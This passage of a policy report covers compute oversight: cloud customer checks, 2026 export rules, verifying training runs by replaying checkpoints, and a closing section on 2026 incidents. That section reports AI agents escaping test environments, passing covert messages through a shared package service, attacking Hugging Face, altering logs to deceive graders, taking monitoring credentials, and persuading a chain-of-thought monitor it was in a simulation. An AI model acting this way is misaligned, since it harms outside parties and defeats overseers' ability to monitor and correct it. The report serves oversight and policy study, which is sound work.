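3. It labels a job as training if the customer says so or if all three figures exceed their thresholds. If only one or two do, it labels the job as potentially training.
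4. Providers report the large jobs to one another or to a central body, with a code in place of the customer's name.
5. The scheme adds together each customer's jobs over time, and jobs at different sites that exchange a lot of data. If the combined total or rate is too high, an inspector investigates.

The threshold for single jobs has to be much lower than the legal threshold, or the parts of a divided run would never be counted. Seferis and Fist suggest a single-job threshold of $10^{24}$ operations for a legal threshold of $10^{26}$.

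The rate of computation limits how quickly anyone could finish a training run. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants a new model within about 18 months, since a later one would be out of date. They would set the limit so that a run below it took at least three years. For a run of $10^{26}$ operations, the limit would be about $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, or around 8,500 A100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

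They also argue that a customer can disguise a job only by adding activity to it, such as extra calculations or meaningless traffic. The training still needs the same computation, so the disguised job remains above the threshold. The scheme therefore depends less on a classifier that recognises training by its pattern.

Seferis and Fist report no experiment, so their conclusion depends on their assumptions. They assume that fewer than ten providers will be capable of frontier training, and that all of them will keep the necessary records, identify their customers and share the results. They acknowledge that sharing would require political agreement between jurisdictions such as the US, the EU and China. The scheme also adds up each customer's jobs under one code, so it works only if the identity checks reveal which accounts have the same owner.

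False alarms may be a bigger problem than Seferis and Fist assume. They accept extra inspections because so few companies can afford frontier training. But one high figure is enough to mark a job as potentially training, and bandwidth alone might be high enough on a research machine with a fast interconnect. In Cankur and colleagues' month of Perlmutter data, more than 11,000 jobs used more than one node. A public operator would need to set a minimum job size and ignore the other two figures for jobs below it.

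Seferis and Fist acknowledge one failure case, which is training split into parts that hardly communicate. They considered this method unproven for large models, citing experiments with up to a billion weights, but public runs have since used it to train models with as many as 72 billion weights.

Public machines may matter more to this problem than their size suggests. A million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI at 40 per cent utilisation come to about $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is above the suggested threshold for a single job. A scheme limited to the largest commercial providers would miss a job of this size on a public machine.

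### The law at the end of 2026

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify all their foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. The identity checks were based on an order that Trump signed in January 2021 to combat cyberattacks, and the training reports were based on Executive Order 14110. Commerce had not completed the rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place. No final version of the rule appears to have followed.

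The US has since turned to export controls to oversee cloud customers. These controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to China. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs them, had decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could therefore rent them in another country.

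The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*). On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a bipartisan push to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

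BIS issued an interim rule without waiting for Congress, and it took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will give significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

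As a form of customer check, the rule requires a supplier to find out whether the data centre knows who owns its customers, and to keep records of the answer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign, which the supplier must resolve before shipping anything. The licence requirement also applies when somebody else uses the data centre to train models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An operator may therefore need to know where its customers' models go, which billing records can't show.

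The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that this equals about 750 H100s. The equivalent in A100s is about 2,400. The rule limits how much hardware a customer can use at once, whereas the thresholds in the AI Act and the revoked order are based on how much computation a model takes. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, so the rule applies to much smaller customers than the EU threshold does. But it applies only to customers with ties to the listed countries, so it would not cover an American or European developer training a dangerous model.

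Parts of the rule may not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it, since BIS had supported a bill to provide that authority. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the company that develops a model and places it on the market. If training takes more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, the developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't require the cloud company to identify the developer or count its computation. Commission guidelines from 2025 treat training with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP as one indication that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. A month of training on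 all of Jetstream2's A100s would just exceed that figure.

### Whether these laws reach public research machines

None of these laws gives the operator of a public research computer a general duty to check what its tenants train. The AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research on a model before it reaches the market. A university that later released a large model could have duties as its developer, but the computing centre would not take on those duties by supplying the GPUs.

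The unfinished US customer rule might have covered some research clouds. The 2021 order's definition of a cloud service includes free services, so Jetstream2 would not have been exempt merely because it is free. Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report clusters capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations per second. Isambard-AI, the largest of the machines described here, reaches about a twentieth of that on 16-bit numbers.

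The November rule could affect public machines outside the US. WilmerHale reads it as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, which would include Bristol. But Bristol would need a licence only if it gave restricted companies access to about a seventh of Isambard-AI, which is very unlikely because the machine is for British researchers and companies. It is more likely that a supplier, before delivering more chips, would ask Bristol how it checks its tenants. Jetstream2 and Perlmutter, which are in the US, appear to be outside the rule because it covers exports to other countries and transfers within them.

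Public operators know more about their tenants than the law requires. Bristol and ACCESS approve projects before they grant time, and tenants sign in with two-factor authentication. Someone who rents a few GPUs with a credit card may face neither check. However, public operators have no legal standard for deciding which training jobs to question, and no outside body to which they must report those jobs.

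### Objections and replies

Customers rent computers expecting that the provider won't examine their work. Heim and colleagues reply that billing records and basic readings are enough for most checks, and that these mostly describe companies, which EU privacy law protects less than individuals. This argument is weaker for a university than for a commercial cloud, because a university's customer may be a single student. A high threshold would exempt the student but not settle every concern, because Heim and colleagues concede that detailed GPU readings can reveal something about a customer's data. The 2024 proposal had no such threshold for its identity checks, which a US advisory committee on telecommunications criticised as ineffective against cyberattacks and harmful to privacy and competition.

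Customer checks have also become very expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, including $41 billion in the US. They expect checks to cost far less in computing because only a few wealthy providers and customers would be above the threshold.

That expectation depends on the threshold staying high. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After three years, a model that once took $10^{25}$ FLOP would take about $4 \times 10^{23}$, less than a project can use on Isambard-AI. To keep tracking the same capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to match, and each reduction would bring in many more customers, increasing both the cost and the loss of privacy.

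American providers worry that foreign customers will choose rivals that ask fewer questions. Egan and Heim think checks would do less commercial harm than a complete ban on Chinese customers, which might push those customers towards Chinese suppliers. They also see an advantage in renting chips over selling them, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall a chip after its sale. The new rule makes no exception for foreign data centres that US companies run, so moving a customer from a foreign operator to an American one abroad wouldn't avoid it.

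Customers might still move to countries with lighter rules. Egan and Heim accept that the US could lose business this way if it acted alone, and they recommend an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. The November rule limits such moves in a different way, by applying to American chips wherever they are. But if customers switch to other hardware, the US loses both control over the chips they use and the records that American suppliers would have required.

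A customer turned away by a commercial provider could apply to use a public research machine instead. Project review would probably stop an applicant with no academic partner or credible research plan. But reviewers have no routine way to learn that another provider has refused the same applicant, and they would not find out through the sharing schemes described here unless public operators took part.

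## Checking a training run from its saved records

A provider's records can show how many GPU-hours a customer used, but not which data the customer trained on. To check that, an overseer needs the customer's own training records and a way to tell whether they are genuine. One method is to repeat small parts of the training and check whether the results match those on record.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an inspection scheme based on this method. The scheme exists only as a design and needs a protected log on every chip, which Monfared and colleagues say even the H100 lacks.

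### From a fingerprint to a re-run

The scheme uses two kinds of record. The chip logs hashes of the model's weights. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing the data even slightly produces a completely different code, so it works like a fingerprint. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the model saw it, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The settings include the random seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices. Shavit calls the overseer the verifier, and an inspection works like this:

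1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the chip, copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage and logs their hash. If the developer knew the moments in advance, it could swap in other weights just before each copy.
2. The developer saves a transcript of every training run.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the logged hashes.
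4. For each hash, the developer has to supply the transcript of a run that produced those weights.
5. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the second checkpoint.
6. If the transcript passes, the verifier uses it to check the data, the total computation and the finished model against the rules.

A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each hash covers only a piece of the model. Shavit thinks a piece is probably enough, because it contains millions of numbers that depend on the data and settings. A developer would struggle to invent a different run that ends in the same numbers, though nobody has proved this.

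### How many chips to inspect

A developer could hide a run by never declaring it. Inspectors would then have to find at least one chip that took part and had logged a hash. The number of inspections needed over the course of the run is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}, \qquad q = \frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right),$$

where $p$ is the desired chance of catching the run and $q$ is the chance that any one inspection finds evidence. The run takes $H$ FLOP over $T$ days, the developer owns $C$ chips, and each chip performs $a$ FLOP a day. Each chip logs its weights $f$ times a day on average, and inspectors take a fresh sample every $T_m$ days.

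Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s spreads a run of $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP over a year. At full speed it needs only 314 of them, or 0.31 per cent. If each chip logs its weights every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those 314 will have a hash after a month. One inspection therefore has about a 0.3 per cent chance of success, and inspectors need 771 in the year for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. Shavit's other results use the same assumptions:

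| Size of the run | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP (PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | Too large for these chips | 60 | 6,020 |

Small runs take many inspections to find. To catch one the size of GPT-3, inspectors would need about one inspection for every four chips. For a run of $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on a machine the size of Isambard-AI, the formula gives about 41 inspections a year.

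The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice as large as $H$. A hash from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped below the limit. The calculation therefore counts only the computation beyond $H$. A verifier can compensate by setting $H$ at half the legal limit.

Sampling can also miss false segments in the transcript itself. If 20 of a run's 100 segments are false, a random sample of ten to re-run has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance is 10 per cent.

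### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so subtracting 1,000 leaves 0, but if it subtracts 1,000 before adding 4, it gets 4. A GPU divides large sums among many small processors, which may combine their results in a different order each time.

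Different GPU models also round differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which an L40S returns 0 and an A100 returns 0.0020 for the same calculation. Such differences can build up over a training run. Jetstream2 has both cards, so a verifier who used one to check work from the other could get different weights even if the tenant was honest.

Verifiers can allow for this with a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the error of a re-run relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

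$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)} .$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, $W_i$ is the checkpoint the developer reported at the end, and $\hat{W}_i$ is the verifier's own result. The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. The segment passes if $e$ is below the tolerance.

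To set the tolerance, the verifier can repeat honest segments several times and see how much the results vary. If honest repeats differ by 2 per cent and a segment with hidden data differs by 20 per cent, a tolerance of 5 per cent would separate them. If the two ranges overlap, the verifier has to choose between accusing some honest developers and missing some false records.

### The 2023 experiments

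Re-running every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so Choi and colleagues looked for less demanding tests that a verifier could apply to the whole run. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run took 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. They also studied published checkpoints from three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights.

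Their main test relies on a model's short-term memory. Just after training on a piece of text, a model predicts it slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen. The advantage peaks at the next checkpoint and then fades. For a piece of text $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the score is

$$M(d,W) = \text{average error on unseen text} - \text{error on } d .$$

If the developer trained on the data it lists for a segment, scores for that data should jump at the next checkpoint. The effect was clearer in the larger Pythia models but seemed weaker near the end of training.

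Choi and colleagues then made four kinds of false record:

| False record | How they made it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | Switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | The weights jumped, and later checkpoints had no memory of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints | Stopped training at the fifth checkpoint and blended its weights with those of a finished model | The invented checkpoints had no memory of the data listed for them |
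| Hidden extra data | Added 50 per cent more web text, or 5 per cent computer code, to one segment | The weights changed more than usual, and a re-run gave a different result; the memory test missed it |
| Data listed but not used | Left out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment's data | Too many of the listed texts had low scores |

A developer could also try to work backwards, choosing data or a data order that steers the weights towards a model it has already trained. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single character in the dataset changes both.

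The new tests used 1 per cent of the data and added an estimated 1.3 per cent to the cost of training. That estimate excludes re-runs, and re-running each of the 18 segments would add another 5.6 per cent.

The tests can miss changes that matter for safety. A developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being detected, or report a false learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights) to hide a suspicious jump. In the earlier example, teaching a model with 7 billion weights to write malicious software took only 100 million tokens, which is 25 of the 35,000 steps in a run that uses 4 million tokens per step.

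The method for fixing the order of the data also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which developers now commonly use in the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so the data doesn't exist when training begins.

### Exact replay since 2023

Several projects in 2026 tried to make re-runs match exactly. *ReplayAudit* (2026) addresses fine-tuning that a customer pays a provider to do. It rejects allowing small differences between runs, because a dishonest provider could make many small changes that each pass the test but add up to a large one. Its re-runs matched bit for bit when the provider and auditor used matching hardware and software, fixed the GPU's calculation settings and saved the full state of the optimiser and random-number generator.

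*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggested whole-number arithmetic as the simplest way to make inference repeatable, since whole numbers add up the same in any order. In *ReplayAudit*'s tests on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, some values fell outside the range that whole-number arithmetic could handle, so the system uses ordinary decimal arithmetic.

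*OPEN-1B* (2026) applies exact replay to the main training run of a language model. Its developers published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer and should get identical weights, so the check doesn't require matching hardware or a tolerance for small differences. However, the model's matrix multiplications ran several times slower than they would have with standard software, and a developer who pays for training by the GPU-hour would be unlikely to accept that slowdown.

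*Training Witnesses* (2026) combines replay with attestation. The verifier first checks that a known program produced the transcript, then replays a sample of the recorded updates. The replay adds evidence that the updates were correct, which attestation alone can't give.

### Storing the checkpoints

All these methods fail if nobody keeps the checkpoints. Suppose a training program saves 14 bytes for each weight. Twelve hold the three numbers from the earlier Perlmutter example, and two hold the shorter copy of the weight that the GPU uses in its calculations. A model with 7 billion weights then needs 98 gigabytes per checkpoint, and 100 checkpoints need 9.8 terabytes. The finished model alone would need 14 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight.

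Saving checkpoints more often makes each segment cheaper to re-run but takes more storage. The table shows this for the run of 35,000 steps, which would take about six weeks on four H100s:

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Time to re-run one segment on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | 3.4 TB | 29 hours |
| 350 | 100 | 9.8 TB | 10 hours |
| 100, as in Open-1B | 350 | 34 TB | 3 hours |

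The training data is smaller. The run's 140 billion tokens would take up about 560 gigabytes at four bytes each.

On a batch cluster, the operator could copy checkpoints from the shared file system before they are deleted from the scratch area. On Jetstream2, each tenant stores its own checkpoints, so it controls the main evidence about its own work. Keeping all 100 checkpoints would also take nearly ten times the default storage quota.

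Deleting a virtual machine can make the surviving checkpoints much less useful. A separate volume normally outlasts the machine, but the system disk may contain the training code, random seeds, logs and exact software versions. Without these, a verifier has the weights at the start and end of a segment but can't repeat the training steps between them.

The operator could at least collect a hash of each checkpoint when the tenant saves it. A hundred hashes take only a few kilobytes, and they would reveal any later change to the files. But they can't restore a deleted checkpoint or show that the tenant produced it by training.

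*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to keep fewer checkpoints. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the data), the researcher combines the checkpoints' hashes into one and publishes it. A random number generated after that determines which segments the verifier will check. The researcher keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. If five of the 100 segments in the example were selected, the tenant would keep five full checkpoints and five sets of final weights, about 630 gigabytes in total.

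Language models often see most of their data only once, so a developer who waited until the end of an epoch to publish a hash might have to store the entire run first. Publishing one every few checkpoints would avoid this. Either way, an investigator who became suspicious a year later could check only the randomly selected segments.

### Six layers of verification

Re-running segments tests whether a developer described a run accurately. Baker and colleagues say an international agreement on AI would raise three other questions: whether the run followed the rules, whether known machines did any undeclared work, and whether the developer has machines the verifier doesn't know about.

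Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. Their RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not yet gone through formal peer review when it was published.

| Layer | How it works | How ready it is, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they run | Some features exist but are probably not secure enough; a fix might mean replacing chips |
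| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware; nobody has a complete method for analysing the data |
| Analogue sensors with re-execution | Sensors estimate a machine's total work; trusted computers re-run samples of what the developer declared | Still needs suitable sensors, trusted computers and better tests for false records |
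| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations, with protection and rewards | Ready to set up; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple and well established; depends on whether staff can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence themselves | Well established; effectiveness unclear |

The three layers that rely on people could therefore provide some assurance soon. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could evade the technical layers until research advances substantially. Kimpson's later experiment with a current probe on one H200 is an early step towards the third layer, but it is still far from monitoring a data centre.

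These proposals are for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and the layers that rely on people may work less well for small projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, but a university model may have three, all of whom depend on the same professor.

### Completeness, confidentiality and cost

A developer can pass every replay test on one run without disclosing another. Baker and colleagues would check for this by adding up the computation in all declared runs and comparing it with the total computation done on the machine. An independent operator such as Bristol can get that total from its scheduler and ask the developer about any GPU-hours missing from the transcripts.

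Much of the difference may have an innocent explanation, because developers run many trials before a final run. A complete record would have to include those trials and any failed runs. A developer could also account for time spent on a hidden model by padding the declared code with calculations it never ran. Baker and colleagues consider this one of the harder tricks to detect.

Completeness is even harder to check on shared research machines because much of their work isn't AI. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish training from other jobs, such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips from logging until someone finds one. Every hash from the chips that do log needs a matching transcript, because a fragment of weights doesn't show whether it came from a large run or a student's exercise. If a student had deleted her files, it would be hard to distinguish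 her from a developer who was hiding something.

Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce, so that nobody can present one long run as several short ones. Researchers often start from a published model instead, so fine-tuning would need an exception. The verifier could compare the starting weights with the published file, but would know only as much about the earlier training as the publisher had disclosed.

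Confidentiality is also unsolved. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see the data, weights and code and will keep them secret. Shavit suggests a trusted cluster, a small computer that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The developer would first hand over only hashes of its files, then load the files themselves onto the cluster for the test. Only the verdict would leave the cluster. The cluster would need hardware compatible with the developer's, and Shavit expects it to be difficult to maintain. For medical records in a FRIDGE tenancy, the cluster might have to be inside the trusted research environment. The home institution would then control access to any evidence against its own researchers.

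The amount of extra computation depends on how much of the training run a verifier repeats. Shavit expects developers to accept an extra 1 per cent much more readily than 20 per cent. Re-running five of the 100 segments in the Jetstream2 example would add 5 per cent, or about two days on four H100s, and use about 26,000 service units. If those units came out of the tenant's allocation, an overseer's decision to check a project could reduce the time it had for research.

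## Oversight inside AI developers' own research clusters after the breaches of 2026

Repeating part of a training run can show whether a developer described the training accurately. It can't show what the model did on the cluster in the meantime. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their assigned environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a network restriction. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line.)

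OpenAI administers its research environment and also owns the models that run there. Each agent's run was in effect a tenant that the environment should have isolated from other runs and from the internet. Unlike a university or a cloud company, OpenAI had no privacy rule or contract against reading everything its tenants did, but it still took more than a week to identify them as the attackers.

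### The design OpenAI published in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the design at that time. Staff signed in through a Microsoft identity service that looked for unusual logins. Kubernetes ran their jobs in containers and limited each job's permissions. The network allowed internet traffic only to approved destinations. For some riskier tasks, OpenAI used gVisor, software that adds a barrier between a container and the host.

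OpenAI gave unreleased model weights the strongest protection. Several people had to approve access to the storage that held them, and each approval expired after a set time. OpenAI was mainly worried about theft, and its account doesn't discuss a model that tries to leave its own environment. It also withheld the details of its detection systems, so outsiders couldn't judge how quickly it would notice a failure.

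In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes what it has changed. The comparison with the 2024 account is approximate, because that account covers OpenAI's research supercomputers in general, while the report concentrates on the environment where the agents ran.

| Part of the design | 2024 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Only to approved destinations | Fewer destinations; independent controls at two levels; measures to stop a job from changing its own network limits |
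| Risky code | gVisor for some tasks | Virtual machines for all high-risk or untrusted code |
| Services that many jobs share | Private links, to avoid routes over the internet | Tighter limits on shared services and private links, or replacement |
| Weights | Approval by several people, for a limited time | Restricted storage and new encryption keys for the model family behind the attack |
| Detection | Details withheld | Common monitoring across research environments; more sensors on hosts; automated reading of models' reasoning |

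In 2024, private links were a security measure because they kept traffic off the internet. By 2026, OpenAI was treating them as a possible way out of isolation, since a job without internet access may still use one to reach a service that has it.

Unlike the operator of a research cloud, OpenAI loses little oversight by moving jobs into virtual machines, because it controls both the host and the virtual machine and can record what its models write.

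### From the first warning to the source

The agents had been leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. The first message that OpenAI found dates from 12 May, during a training run, so the behaviour began in training and not in the July tests. Staff had several chances to notice it:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the messages, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders in charge of incident response did not learn how significant the messages were |
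| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service | Staff found that someone had taken administrator control, shut the service down and saved its storage; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
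| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it and almost eight weeks after the internal team's observation in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

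Better sensors alone would not have been enough. On 27 June the security tool worked and the responders correctly identified the source, but they let the run continue. This mistake is easy to make because an evaluation of hacking ability is supposed to produce suspicious activity.

GPU readings would probably not have helped either. The agents were approved models running on approved hardware, so their power use and GPU-hours could have looked normal. An overseer needed to know what the agents were trying to do and which computers they contacted.

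### The records behind the reconstruction

OpenAI's investigators worked from the saved storage of the package service and the transcripts of the agents' runs, which contain each model's reasoning and actions. They also had files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. The report's timeline gives the times of many individual requests to the minute, so detailed logs of at least some services must have survived.

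On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the saved files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this exchange. Neither company's records alone had been enough to establish this.

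Many research jobs had also shared a credential for the package service until OpenAI withdrew it in early July. When jobs share a credential, a log can show that one of them made a request, but an investigator has to work out which one from other evidence, such as the time or the network address.

Some models tried to deceive the automated graders by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. But on 19 July, agents obtained credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool, and with more time they might have been able to interfere with the operator's records too.

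Judging by the new controls, OpenAI's monitoring had varied between research environments, and responders had no quick way to stop every run of a particular evaluation. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But these had mostly covered models that helped staff write code, and had covered training and evaluation less.

OpenAI now wants the monitors to cover every job in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the job. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would probably have had to stop the evaluation, because they knew the activity was real.

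According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate already knowing what to look for, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

Reading a model's reasoning also takes a lot of computation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computation as the work it covers. At that rate, monitoring a job of a million GPU-hours would take another 200,000. Basic GPU readings take far less computation to collect, but they don't show the model's reasoning.

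### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

Anthropic's incidents had a different cause. Its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations that a partner company had built. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access, so they didn't have to break out to reach it. The incidents are therefore little evidence of how secure Anthropic's own clusters are, but they show much more about its records.

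US Representative Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic on 2 September that the earliest incident the company had disclosed by then went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic had started to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its own breach. Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's systems would ever have caught the incidents on their own.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

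Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. According to its later assessment, the company found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access. In August 2026, while gathering material for outside reviewers, staff found more transcripts that belonged in that group. One contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million, about 2 per cent. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

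A search like this depends on how well the reviewing model judges what it reads. Anthropic tested its new chain-of-thought monitors on the original three incidents and found that they would have missed one. The model under test had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning persuaded the monitor. (Separate monitors that block actions as they happen did catch this behaviour reliably.)

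The model being monitored writes its own chain of thought, so it can be incomplete or wrong, like a log that a tenant keeps about itself. A record of network connections would have shown contact with outside computers regardless of what the model wrote. Casar asked whether anybody collected such records for these evaluations and who was responsible for reading them, and he complained that Anthropic's reply didn't address the question.

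Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Training needed a modified version because, if an alarm affects a model's reward, training can teach the model to evade the alarm instead of giving up the behaviour. Anthropic says it designed the modified classifier to avoid encouraging this, and it paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it made the changes.

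The company had begun a wider security effort in April, before it knew of any incident. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, retired some shared internal services and expanded monitoring of individual hosts. OpenAI had described the same default for outbound traffic in 2024, but its agents got out through a shared service, so removing such services may matter as much as blocking traffic.

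Anthropic also found cases in which staff had dismissed a working monitor's warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents behaved, and they published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but leaves out the messages in May, the alert on 27 June and the activity on 19 July. It also leaves out the training in which, OpenAI says, the models learned some of this behaviour.

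The public depends mainly on OpenAI for the history of the missed warnings. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. The attack itself is easier to confirm because Hugging Face has records from its own machines.

Anthropic gave METR broader access under an agreement that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

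Members of Congress received much less. Casar wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for, and argued that without them nobody outside the company could test its claim that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic later published the transcript of the incident that worried it most, which lets outsiders check its reading of that case but not the others.

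Reviewers have a harder time confirming that they have every relevant transcript. Anthropic didn't know that its first set was incomplete. As with training transcripts, a reviewer would have to compare the transcripts with the scheduler's records and, for tests on a partner's machines, with the partner's records.

### The security risk of letting evaluators in

Every account that a developer gives an auditor is another account that an attacker could steal. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine this trade-off for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They draw on input from 39 experts, including staff from AI developers and evaluators. Google supported the project.

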